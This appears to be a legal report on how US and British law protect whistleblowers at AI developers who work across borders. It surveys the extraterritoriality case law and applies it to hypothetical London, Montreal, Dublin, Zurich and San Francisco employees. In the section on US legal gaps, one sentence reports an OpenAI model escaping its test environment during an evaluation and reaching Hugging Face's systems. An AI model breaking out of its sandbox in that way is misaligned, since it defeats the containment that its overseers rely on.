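# Protecting AI-Lab Whistleblowers Across National Borders

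## Why it matters where an AI developer's staff work

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger, or give workers a remedy if they are punished. They are part of employment law, and nearly all of them are national or, in federations such as the United States, a mixture of national and state law. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hire in many countries. An engineer in London and an engineer in San Francisco can work on the same model for the same manager and learn of the same danger, but different statutes determine whether each can report it and keep their job. Sometimes there is also a dispute about which country's or state's statute applies.

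### What the law does, and five questions to ask of it

A whistleblower law can only deter a dismissal, by allowing a court or agency to order the employer to take the worker back or pay compensation. Dismissal is one form of retaliation, which means any harm done to a worker because of a report, including demotion, a threat or the loss of shares. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous survey in which one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels and thought outright dismissal less likely.

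These laws place little burden on companies because, as *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out, an employer complies simply by not retaliating. The paper also concedes the main objection, that a very broad law might let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor. Legislators therefore protect only reports that meet certain conditions, which are called protected disclosures. Five questions determine whether a person has made a protected disclosure and what good it will do.

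1. Whom does the law cover? Employees usually qualify. Contractors, interns, unpaid advisers and people who have already left may not, and Wilson and colleagues want legislators to name contractors, advisers and interns expressly.
2. Where does the law apply? Some statutes protect only people who work inside the country, while others reach some who work abroad, which lawyers call extraterritorial protection. Legislators often leave the point open, and judges then have to decide it.
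3. What may a person report? California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of illegal acts, while New York's also covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety. The worker typically does not have to be right, only to have reasonable cause to believe the allegation.
4. Who may receive the report? Wilson and colleagues distinguish the employer itself, a government body such as a regulator, and everyone else, including the press. A law may protect a report to one of these and leave the same report to another unprotected.
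5. What remedy follows, and how soon? American aviation workers have 90 days to complain of retaliation to a federal labour agency. The agency's investigation of a complaint by John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing, took nearly four years.

A worker needs a favourable answer to all of these questions. For example, a statute that defines danger broadly does not protect an engineer in Montreal if it applies only in New York.

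Retaliation is also hard to prove, even when the law plainly applies. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders have almost no way to tell which account is true.

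### Why AI developers' own staff are the likeliest source of a warning

The people who built a model are often the only ones able to recognise its risks. Bullock and Arnold base their case for protection on this. They also consider having governments collect the information themselves through safety tests before release, outside audits and incident reports, few of which the United States required when they wrote in June 2025. But they expect insiders to matter even under much heavier regulation, and they cite securities trading as evidence. Disclosure rules are long established there, yet the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its reward programme began in 2012.

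Staff at the AI companies had made a similar argument a year earlier. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues wrote that developers hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and that governments could demand only some of it and the public none. They argued that current and former employees were therefore "among the few people who can hold them accountable", but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped these employees from speaking to anyone except the company. According to TIME, eleven of the thirteen signatories were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

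The signatories asked the companies for four promises:

- to drop any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with a person's shares;
- to set up an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to tolerate open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay safe;
- not to retaliate against someone who makes confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

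They accepted a limit on the last of these, which is that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. None of the four requires legislation. A company could in principle make such promises to its staff in every country at once, which no single legislature can easily do, but it could also withdraw them.

The letter's signatories complained that ordinary legal protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them broke no rule. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose routine internal evaluation shows that a new model can, with a little manipulation, plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get round, releases the model and misstates the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but it is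 highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. Bullock and Arnold doubted that, under the law as it stood in mid-2025, an employee who told a government agency in confidence and was then dismissed would have any legal recourse.

Sayidali and colleagues made the same point in August 2026 with a real incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, its protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations. California's SB 53, a newer law on frontier AI, protects some warnings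 about danger, but only if the feared harm is catastrophic, meaning over 50 people killed or injured, or losses of $1 billion. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would set a lower threshold.

All of these writers want new legislation, and Ganz and Koch worked on both the 2025 paper and the 2026 article. Readers can easily check their account of the statutes, but it is harder to know how many people stay silent because of the gap. One employee in the survey did not know of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Wilson and colleagues published such quotations before the survey's full results, so the quotations show that the fear exists but give little idea of how common it is.

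### How a multinational developer employs people

A developer with staff in ten countries is rarely a single company in law. The parent company typically controls the models and decides when to release them. Abroad, it usually works through subsidiaries, which are separate companies that it owns. A subsidiary is often the employer named in the contract, and it pays the salary. But the worker's shares may come from the parent, and the manager who assigns the work and writes the performance review may be in another country. A worker who suffers retaliation then has to find out which company was responsible and whether a local court can order that company to do anything.

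Some people work for a developer without being its employees. Contractors sell their services, directly or through an agency. Others have an "employer of record", a firm that formally employs staff on behalf of a client. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity behind Wikipedia, uses this arrangement in Britain. When its UK staff sought union recognition, their employer of record, Safeguard, emailed them about the talks in October 2026, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). Remote employees may live in a province or country where the developer has no office.

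In September 2026, OpenAI's website listed jobs in London, Dublin, Paris, Munich, Stockholm, Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore, Sydney, São Paulo, Mumbai and Abu Dhabi, as well as remote jobs in India and Ontario. Many of these jobs were in sales or customer support, but some were closer to safety work, such as a remote job in Ontario for a strategist on cyber threats in a team called Critical Harm Operations.

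Anthropic (2025) listed offices in London, Dublin, Zurich, Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru, announced two more in Paris and Munich, and reported that its workforce in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had tripled in a year. It describes the Zurich office as "research-focused". It later announced an office in Sydney, and by April 2026 its *Join our team* page listed jobs there. Google DeepMind is based in London and owned by a Californian group. Meta opened AI research laboratories in Paris in 2015 and in Montreal in 2017.

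Where employees work can determine whether a noncompete clause stops them from joining a competitor. California refuses to enforce these clauses, and in 2023 it extended the ban to agreements made elsewhere, as TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* explains. Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, has no such ban, and Google confirmed that it uses the clauses "selectively". Two researchers in the same corporate group can therefore have quite different freedom to leave, even before either has reported anything.

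### Objections from London

Events at Google DeepMind in 2026 show that staff outside the United States also raise serious objections to a developer's conduct. In late April Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. In early May two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff tied to the London office, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The workers wanted Google to restore an earlier pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The union reported 98% support in a vote of its own members at DeepMind, not of the staff as a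 whole.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the meetings that followed, staff felt that management was not taking them seriously. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by the magazine WIRED, again gives the number of eligible staff as roughly 1,000. Google said it had "acted in good faith from the outset". By 1 December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) described a vote as coming soon and gave the figure as 1,200.

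Union recognition would give these employees the right to bargain as a group, but it would not make them protected whistleblowers, because whistleblower law protects an individual who has made a particular kind of report. Recognition may not even give them a say over the contracts that started the dispute. The employees told Steinhorn that, in management's view, bargaining covers matters such as hours and holiday but not which technologies the staff agree to build.

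Some employees acted alone. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in DeepMind's London office, circulated articles internally about Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon hold with Israel. By her account, the company deleted posts containing the word "genocide". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) attributes her resignation on 20 October 2026 to existing military contracts rather than "speculative fears" about AI. She then spoke publicly despite a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Other London staff also resented the ban, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Google has since told its UK staff that it will not enforce the ban against people who criticise the company after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over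 Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

One current DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to human existence than about military contracts. Alex Turner is an exception, having fought the Pentagon deal from inside DeepMind before leaving. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* includes a photograph of Turner outside a Google office in San Francisco. Staff of the same corporate group on two continents were objecting to a contract that Google had signed with the American government. The London staff had taken their objections to the chief executive of an American company, and the first public body to consider their request for a union was British.

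### Five test cases

To compare the rules on the same facts, suppose that a Californian AI developer has publicly promised to run a certain safety test before releasing any new model. Managers in California release the latest model without running the test, and five employees find out.

| Employee | Formal employer | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| London researcher | The developer's British subsidiary | Reports to managers in the United States |
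| Montreal engineer | Its Canadian subsidiary | Works remotely |
| Dublin safety analyst | Its Irish subsidiary | Works in a member state of the European Union |
| Zurich researcher | The company that runs its Swiss office | Works in Europe but outside the European Union |
| San Francisco employee | The Californian parent company | Is an Indian citizen on a work visa |

All five have the same information. They know the company broke a public promise, but not whether it broke a law. They also cannot show that the model is dangerous, because nobody ran the test.

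## How US courts treat whistleblowers who work abroad

American law probably will not help an employee in Montreal or London who loses a job for objecting to the Californian developer's missing safety test. Since 2006, staff abroad have tried to use two federal anti-retaliation provisions, and they have nearly always lost because of where they worked.

The older provision is section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had sustained a huge fraud on its shareholders partly by silencing employees who tried to report it. Section 806 forbids companies to fire, demote, threaten or otherwise punish employees for reporting suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can win back the job and lost pay. The provision covers companies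 that have registered securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file reports with it, and their subsidiaries. Employees of a privately held developer may therefore have no claim, wherever they work.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a second provision, for people who report to the SEC. They can go straight to court, have six years to do so, and can recover double back pay. It is also unclear whether a broken promise about AI safety could count as securities fraud, but that matters only if a person in another country can use these provisions.

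### The presumption and its two steps

Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, American judges read a statute as not applying to conduct abroad unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The Supreme Court has reasoned that applying American law to events in another country can cause friction with that country, and that members of Congress usually have domestic problems in mind when they write a law. The presumption does not limit what Congress may do, so Congress could extend whistleblower protection to an engineer in London if it said so clearly.

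In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out two steps for applying the presumption:

1. Judges check whether Congress clearly indicated that the particular provision applies abroad. If it did, a claim about foreign conduct can go ahead.
2. If it did not, they identify the provision's focus, meaning the conduct it regulates or the people and interests it protects. They then determine whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

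At the second step, the claim can proceed if the relevant conduct took place in the United States and fails if it took place abroad, regardless of where everything else happened. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the judges take the focus to be.

### Why the job matters more than the fraud

The first of the appeals court cases involved Carnero, an Argentine citizen who worked for the Argentine and Brazilian subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, an American company. Argentine law governed his contract, but he often travelled to Massachusetts to meet supervisors. He said that the parent company's staff there exercised "extensive and continuous control" over his work. In 2006 the First Circuit nevertheless held that section 806 did not protect him, because he lived in Latin America and foreign companies employed him directly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California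 and other western states, later summarised these facts in *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc.* (FindLaw).

*Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014) was an easier case. Liu, a citizen and resident of Taiwan, worked for the Chinese subsidiary of a German company with shares listed in New York. Reuters' *Why foreign workers are not shielded by federal whistleblower laws* (2024) recounts that Liu took bribery allegations to the SEC. Liu sued under Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation provision. The Second Circuit did not need to identify that provision's focus, because it considered the facts "extraterritorial by any reasonable definition". Liu's employer had no American parent, so the decision is a weak guide for staff of a Californian company.

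The D.C. Circuit gave the fullest reasoning in *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022). Christopher Garvey, an American citizen, was a lawyer for Morgan Stanley's subsidiaries in Tokyo and then Hong Kong. Between late 2014 and early 2016 he told superiors in New York that he suspected colleagues of insider trading, market manipulation and tax fraud, and he flew there to help with an internal investigation. By his account, the company then cut his pay and advised him to look for another job. He resigned in February 2016. Hong Kong law governed his contract, which gave Hong Kong's courts exclusive jurisdiction.

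At the first step, the judges found nothing in section 806 about work abroad. Congress knew how to write laws that reach other countries and had done so elsewhere in the same act, for example in a criminal provision against retaliation. In 2010, shortly after the Supreme Court applied the presumption strictly to a securities case, Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act by expressly allowing the SEC to bring some fraud cases over foreign conduct. The Dodd-Frank Act also widened section 806 to include subsidiaries, but it added nothing about staff in other countries.

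Garvey argued that because section 806 covers foreign companies with securities registered in the United States, it must also cover their employees abroad. The court answered that a law can bind a company with foreign operations without governing how it treats its staff abroad. The Supreme Court had reasoned the same way in 1991 about the main federal law against job discrimination. Garvey also noted that section 806 refers to the laws against wire fraud and securities fraud, which may apply abroad. The court thought this link too weak, because an employee who sues under section 806 needs only a reasonable belief that someone broke those laws.

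Garvey's more central argument, at the second step, was that the focus of section 806 is preventing fraud and that the frauds he had reported affected American markets. If he had been right, section 806 would protect many people who work in foreign offices, because a large fraud at a company listed in New York harms American investors wherever it takes place.

The D.C. Circuit held instead that the focus is the employment relationship. Section 806 forbids a company to punish an employee "in the terms and conditions of employment", and nobody can use it to sue for fraud. The rules about which appeals court hears a case also work only if the violation happened, or the employee lived, in the United States. The judges accepted that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a whole to protect investors, but they had to identify the focus of Section 806 alone, which gives a remedy to employees.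 Since Garvey had worked only in Asia, under a contract governed by Hong Kong law, his claim was foreign.

He also argued that managers in the United States had directed the retaliation. The court replied with a line from an earlier Supreme Court case that "general corporate activity", such as decision-making, cannot alone make a case domestic. This seems to be the weakest part of the opinion. Cutting a particular employee's pay in retaliation is exactly what section 806 forbids, rather than general corporate activity, and if a manager in New York decides to do it, one can fairly argue that at least part of the retaliation happens there. The court avoided this result by considering where the employment relationship as a whole was located instead of where the decision was made. That choice matters a great deal for AI developers, whose managers in California may decide what happens to staff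 on several continents.

Garvey filed his complaint in August 2016 and lost more than six years later, in December 2022, because the statute did not cover him.

### Oracle's project manager in Montreal

Tayo Daramola's situation was the closest to that of a remote engineer at an AI developer. A Canadian citizen living in Montreal, he worked from home for Oracle Canada, a subsidiary of the Californian software company Oracle. In July 2017 the company made him lead manager for installing Campus Store Solution, a subscription service for college bookstores, at institutions in Texas, Utah and Washington. Daramola came to believe that Oracle was defrauding these customers by promising features it could not deliver, at least at the agreed price. He reported this to a sister company, Oracle America, and to the SEC.

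Daramola then lost his role as project manager. A supervisor at Oracle America offered him another project, withdrew the offer when he again refused to take part in what he saw as fraud, and lowered his performance rating. He resigned and sued in a federal court in California. According to Reuters, Oracle has said its own investigation found the allegations baseless. The trial judge dismissed the case on territorial grounds, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2024, so neither court decided who was right.

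By then, every court that had considered the first step had reached the same answer, so it was no longer seriously disputed. The appeal depended on whether Daramola's employment relationship was in the United States or Canada.

| Ties to the United States | Ties to Canada |
|---|---|
| Supervisors were in the United States | Daramola was a Canadian citizen |
| He worked with American colleagues and customers | He lived in Canada throughout |
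| He submitted his hours to Oracle America | Oracle Canada was his formal employer |
| He regularly used Oracle's American servers | Canadian law governed his contract |
| An American corporation owned Oracle Canada | He sent his resignation to Oracle Canada |

The judges held that a Canadian employee, a Canadian employer, a contract under Canadian law and a home in Canada were "fundamental features" that together outweighed the job's connections to the United States. They did not assign weights to the individual facts. They called his American duties "incidental to his foreign employment", though his job consisted of running projects for customers in three American states. That description is surprising, but it follows from treating the employment relationship as more important than the content of the work.

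Daramola relied heavily on Oracle's requirement that all employees work through its main server in California, which he argued meant that everything he did for the company passed through the state. The judges answered that no court had accepted such a theory, and that connections to American servers are so common that accepting it would effectively abolish the presumption against extraterritoriality. The second reason would carry less weight for an engineer abroad who trains a model in an American data centre, because that is less common than logging in to a company system. But the engineer would probably still lose, because their employer, contract and home would be abroad.

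The decision left open whether Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation provision has the same focus as section 806. No appeals court had identified the provision's focus, and the Ninth Circuit treated the two alike because Daramola had not argued that they differed. A future employee could argue that the provision's focus is getting information to the SEC, which happens in the United States even if the informant is in Canada. Congress built the provision around reports to the SEC, and Dodd-Frank offers rewards for them. But Liu had also gone to the SEC and lost, so employees abroad can't rely on this argument for protection.

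### California's own presumption

Daramola also sued under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute. California applies a presumption similar to the federal one. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court explained that state legislators do not intend a law to govern events outside California unless they clearly express that intention or it can reasonably be inferred from the law's language, purpose, subject matter or history. This test is somewhat looser than the federal one, since a reasonable inference may be enough. The Ninth Circuit still rejected Daramola's claim because it found nothing in the statute to overcome the presumption and not enough relevant conduct in California.

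The judges also cited *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020), in which a California appeals court refused to extend the state's labour laws to people who live and work outside the state but whose work is "focused on activities and people actually in California". Many researchers who work abroad for an AI developer fit that description closely, since the model they work on, the team running the project and the executives who decide on the model's release may all be in California.

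A contract that names California law does not by itself extend the state's whistleblower protections to someone working abroad. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington considered such a contract in *Smith v. Coupang, Inc.* in March 2025. Philip Smith, a compliance lawyer working in Seoul, had raised concerns with several officers of the online retailer Coupang, only one of whom was clearly in California. The court held that a "crucial element" of the retaliation had to take place in California, and that the contract did not make this one officer's presence there enough. It dismissed the claim under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code but left Smith free to try again with more facts.

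Smith did better under the law of Washington State, where judges can award damages for a dismissal that violates public policy. The judge let this claim continue because the decision to dismiss him had allegedly been made in Seattle. The Washington Supreme Court had earlier let a non-resident use the state's discrimination law, because employers there could otherwise discriminate freely against people living elsewhere. Smith's equivalent claim under California law failed because he had neither worked nor earned wages in California. An employee abroad may therefore have a better chance if the managers responsible are in Seattle rather than San Francisco, although one early ruling is weak evidence for this.

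### Work "intertwined" with an American parent

The appeals courts did not exclude every employee abroad. The D.C. Circuit accepted that someone working overseas might be "so intertwined" with the American parent company that applying section 806 to them would count as domestic. The Ninth Circuit agreed and stressed that each case depends on its context, but neither court gave an example of such an employee.

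The courts have found the most obvious connections to the United States insufficient, including Carnero's frequent visits to Massachusetts, Garvey's American citizenship, and Daramola's American supervisors. But all three had contracts under foreign law. *Smith v. Coupang* gives some idea of what might happen when the contract is American.

Smith is a US citizen who signed an employment agreement in December 2020 with the predecessor of Coupang's American parent company. He began working remotely from Amsterdam, then moved to Seoul to work for the Korean subsidiary. In mid-2021 he reported that Coupang had done business with Iranian entities and pressed the company to disclose this to the SEC. Coupang put him on leave in September, and a company lawyer in Seattle sent his dismissal letter in January 2022.

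The Seattle judge allowed the section 806 claim to go ahead even though Smith worked in Korea. California law governed the employment agreement, the parent company was directly involved in managing the subsidiary, and Smith had spent much of a short time there on American securities matters. Many of the retaliatory decisions were allegedly made in Washington and California. Coupang pointed out that a second agreement, covering the Korean assignment, specified Korean law. The judge left that dispute for later because at this stage a court assumes the employee's plausible allegations are true.

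The ruling contains a serious error. The judge called Smith's American citizenship a key difference from the earlier cases, which he believed "all concerned non-citizens". But Garvey was an American citizen, and the D.C. Circuit had held that his citizenship did not help him. The weight the judge gave to decisions made in the United States is also hard to reconcile with *Garvey*. Without those two points, the choice of Californian law is the strongest remaining reason for treating Smith differently.

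In *Washington Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss SOX Whistleblower Claim* (2025), Proskauer, a law firm that represents employers, described the ruling as troubling for the predictability of the law and suggested that it might prove an outlier. In April 2026 the two sides agreed to drop the case, as Adlin (2026) reported in *Coupang, Ex-In-House Lawyer To Drop Iran Whistleblower Suit*, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

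Six weeks after the Seattle ruling, a federal judge in Washington, D.C. took a stricter view. Marseilles Jefferson was a cybersecurity administrator at a US military site in Germany for Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a listed American defence contractor. He alleged that SAIC had demoted and then dismissed him after he reported misleading figures in its statements to the SEC and shareholders. According to Proskauer, the judge dismissed his section 806 claim in May 2025 because he worked exclusively in Germany and had not alleged that American law governed his contract. A job on an American base can therefore count as foreign employment under section 806, even when the employer is an American company rather than a foreign subsidiary.

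Jefferson has had more success under a different statute, the Defense Contractor Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects employees of Pentagon contractors who disclose gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or breaches of law connected with a contract. A ruling of 26 August 2026, in LAW.co's *Jefferson v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2026), sends his claim under this act to trial. Jefferson had warned that the site's new head of cybersecurity was trying to get round security policies. The judge found that a jury could treat these warnings as protected disclosures and conclude that they contributed to his dismissal.

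The August opinion does not discuss whether the act applies in Germany, so it is not a precedent for protection abroad. But it shows that losing under section 806 does not necessarily end a foreign-based employee's case, which matters for developers that supply the Pentagon. The act might not help the London staff who opposed Google's Pentagon contract, because they objected to the deal itself and had not reported mismanagement or a breach of law in carrying it out.

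### Remote work and the gap left for Congress

Daramola's lawyer, Mary Schultz, told Reuters that the Ninth Circuit had failed to deal with the realities of remote work. In her view, American law must protect remote employees who protect American customers, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act depends on them to speak up.

This criticism has considerable merit. A company normally chooses which subsidiary signs an employment contract and usually drafts the clause on governing law. The choice of subsidiary and the governing law both counted heavily against Daramola. A developer can manage an engineer in Montreal exactly as it manages one in San Francisco, yet keep the Montreal engineer outside section 806 through ordinary paperwork, even without intending to.

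But Schultz's argument is more persuasive as a reason to change the law than as a reading of section 806. It makes protection depend on whom the report would help, which is close to the argument about American investors that Garvey lost. It would also put a support worker in Mumbai who serves customers in Texas under American employment law as well as Indian law, and courts in the two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same dismissal. According to Zuckerman Law's *Does the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower law protect employees working outside the United States?*, the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in section 806 cases, gave a similar reason for its decision in *Perez v. Citigroup* (2019), warning of conflicts with foreign law and inconsistent results for employees.

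In the Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially*, William Dodge, a specialist in the reach of American law, thinks that *Garvey* interpreted the Sarbanes-Oxley Act correctly but that the Act leaves a significant gap. The Supreme Court requires judges to examine each provision separately, so the D.C. Circuit was right not to rely on the Act's general purpose. Congress had also expressly extended other provisions abroad, but not section 806. However, many listed companies have large foreign operations, and legal violations there can damage them as much as violations at home. Section 806 does not protect staff who know about these foreign violations, so they have good reason to keep quiet. Dodge concludes that only Congress can fill the gap.

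His analysis of the statute is convincing, but he overstates how settled the matter was. He writes that section 806 applies only to employees working in the United States, although the D.C. Circuit had left room for "intertwined" employment. He also describes the Labor Department's interpretation as consistent, but the department's Administrative Review Board had taken a broader view in *Blanchard v. Exelis Systems Corp* (2017), where, as Zuckerman Law explains, it interpreted the provision in light of the statute's purpose. The board changed course two years later in *Hu v. PTC*, which Proskauer quotes, and made the employee's "permanent or principal worksite" the key factor, even if managers in the United States had ordered the retaliation.

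A future board could change its position again, but this would probably not help staff abroad much. The D.C. Circuit considered the statute clear and interpreted it without deferring to the board, so an employee who won before a more sympathetic board could still lose on appeal.

### The Montreal engineer and the London researcher

The Montreal engineer is in almost the same position as Daramola, who also worked remotely from Montreal for the Canadian subsidiary of a Californian company. If Canadian law governs the engineer's contract, a federal court in California would almost certainly dismiss a claim under section 806, and very probably one under Dodd-Frank. It would not help that managers in California skipped the safety test and ordered the engineer's firing, or that the model runs on Californian servers. A claim under section 1102.5 would fail too, because *McPherson* excludes non-residents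 whose work outside the state merely concerns people and activities inside it. The engineer could still argue that Dodd-Frank has a different focus, but only after reporting to the SEC.

The San Francisco employee, though an Indian citizen, would not face this obstacle because the job is in California. Citizenship is at most one of several factors, and the place of work usually matters far more.

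The London researcher reports to managers in the United States, as Carnero and Daramola did. If the researcher has an English contract with the British subsidiary, that reporting line would be very unlikely to make the employment American. The researcher might instead be an American whom the developer moved from San Francisco, and who kept a contract with the Californian parent under Californian law. *Smith v. Coupang* would then support a claim under section 806, if the developer's securities bring it within that provision. The developer would cite *Garvey* and the 2025 ruling against Jefferson, and could add that the Seattle judge was wrong about Garvey's citizenship. The researcher might get past a motion to dismiss, but could not count on it when deciding whether to report the missing test.

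## How British tribunals treat whistleblowers with ties to more than one country

British law protects the London researcher much more reliably than American law does, because the researcher works in London. Cases are harder when someone works abroad for a British employer, or works in Britain for managers based elsewhere. Tribunals have ruled many times on work abroad but far less on managers abroad, although a Californian developer's British staff may well have them.

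### A statute that does not state its reach

The main statute is the Employment Rights Act 1996, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Parliament added its whistleblowing rules through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. Dismissing an employee because of a protected disclosure is automatically unfair. Employers must also not subject a worker to a "detriment", the Act's word for harm such as a demotion or a hostile investigation, because of such a disclosure. Workers bring these claims in an employment tribunal, and either side can appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal and then to the higher courts.

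In 1999, Parliament repealed section 196 of the Act, which covered employment outside Great Britain, and put no general rule in its place. Read literally, the Act then covered anyone with an employment contract anywhere in the world. The Court of Appeal traced how judges responded in *Foreign and Commonwealth Office & Ors v Bamieh* (2019). In *Lawson v Serco* (2006), Lord Hoffmann thought it "inconceivable" that Parliament had meant to give rights to people who worked abroad and had no connection with Great Britain, so the courts had to infer a limit.

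Lord Hoffmann started from a general rule that the place of work decides the matter. Having a British employer, being British or being recruited in Britain is not enough to displace it. But he accepted exceptions and gave two examples. One was an employee posted abroad for the purposes of a business carried on in Britain, such as a newspaper's foreign correspondent. The other was someone working in a British enclave, such as a military base.

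The Supreme Court widened the exceptions in *Duncombe* (2011). The British government had employed teachers in European schools on the Continent. English law governed their contracts, and the schools were international enclaves with little connection to the countries around them. Baroness Hale held that an employee abroad needs "much stronger connections" with Great Britain and its employment law than with any other legal system.

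*Ravat* (2012) involved a man who lived in Britain but worked in Libya for 28 days at a time, for a company based near Aberdeen. Lord Hope asked whether the connection with Great Britain and British employment law was strong enough that Parliament would have thought it appropriate for a British tribunal to hear the claim, and he found that it was. He added that people who both live and work abroad need an especially strong connection.

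In *Stena Drilling PTE Limited v Tristan Smith* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal described four kinds of worker but warned that the categories are not exhaustive.

| Where the person lives and works | What the person must show |
|---|---|
| Works in Great Britain | Usually nothing more |
| Works in several countries, as an airline pilot does | A base in Great Britain |
| Lives in Great Britain and commutes to a job abroad | A sufficiently strong connection with Great Britain and its employment law |
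| Lives and works abroad | An overwhelmingly closer connection with Great Britain than with the country of work |

*Stena* also separates the reach of the Act from the question of which country's courts may hear a case. Tristan Smith worked on drilling vessels for a Singaporean company, under a contract that chose Singaporean law. The appeal judge accepted that the Act's rules on unfair dismissal covered him, but sent the case back because the first tribunal had not properly established that it could hear a claim against a company in Singapore. Someone who habitually works in London does not have this problem, because section 15C of the Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982 lets employees sue in the part of the United Kingdom where they habitually work, wherever the employer is based.

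### Whistleblowers who worked abroad

Most of these principles come from ordinary dismissal cases. Whistleblowers have argued, so far without success, that they should have an easier test because the public benefits from what they report.

In *Smania v Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), the Employment Appeal Tribunal heard the case of an Italian banker who had alleged financial malpractice and lost his job. Smania lived and paid tax in Singapore, and worked there under a Singaporean contract. His only link with Britain was the bank's head office. His lawyer conceded that he could not pass the ordinary test and asked for a looser one.

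The argument relied on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information as well as express it, "regardless of frontiers". If a global bank fails, it is likely to do the most damage in its home country, whose government may have to rescue it. The British public therefore had an interest in hearing what an employee in Singapore knew. The lawyer argued that judges should interpret the Act so that such employees would dare to speak.

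Mr Justice Langstaff, the tribunal's president, rejected this argument for several reasons. The Convention did not apply in Singapore. The claimant was the speaker, not a member of the British public who had been unable to hear him, and it was unclear what the British state had done to prevent anyone from listening. A statute also has one meaning, so it could not reach further abroad for bankers than for everyone else. If it covered all disclosures, it would apply to a huge number of people around the world. Finally, section 196 was still in force when Parliament enacted the whistleblowing rules, which suggests that Parliament did not intend them to have a special reach abroad.

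The reasoning is persuasive on facts as weak as Smania's. Garvey later made a similar argument in the D.C. Circuit about American investors, and it failed there too. But Langstaff accepted that the British public's interest in a disclosure might count when a tribunal applies the ordinary test to particular facts, even though it cannot change the test. An employee abroad who warned of a danger to people in Britain could rely on that interest, but only alongside other connections to Britain that Smania did not have.

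The Court of Appeal considered free expression again in 2018, when it heard the cases of Jeffery and Green together. Devereux Chambers, which acted for Green's employer, explains both cases in *Court of Appeal rules on territoriality* (2018). Green lived in Lebanon and worked in Saudi Arabia for SIG Trading, under a contract governed by English law. He argued that Article 10 applied whenever an employer carried out or decided on the retaliation in Great Britain, wherever the employee worked.

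Lord Justice Underhill answered that, on Green's argument, Britain would have to protect a Japanese employee of a Japanese company, working in Japan, whose manager rebuked him during a one-day business trip to London for having made a responsible disclosure. The court thought this connection to Britain far too accidental. It also refused to adopt a more generous version of the *Lawson* and *Ravat* test for whistleblowers, and Green lost.

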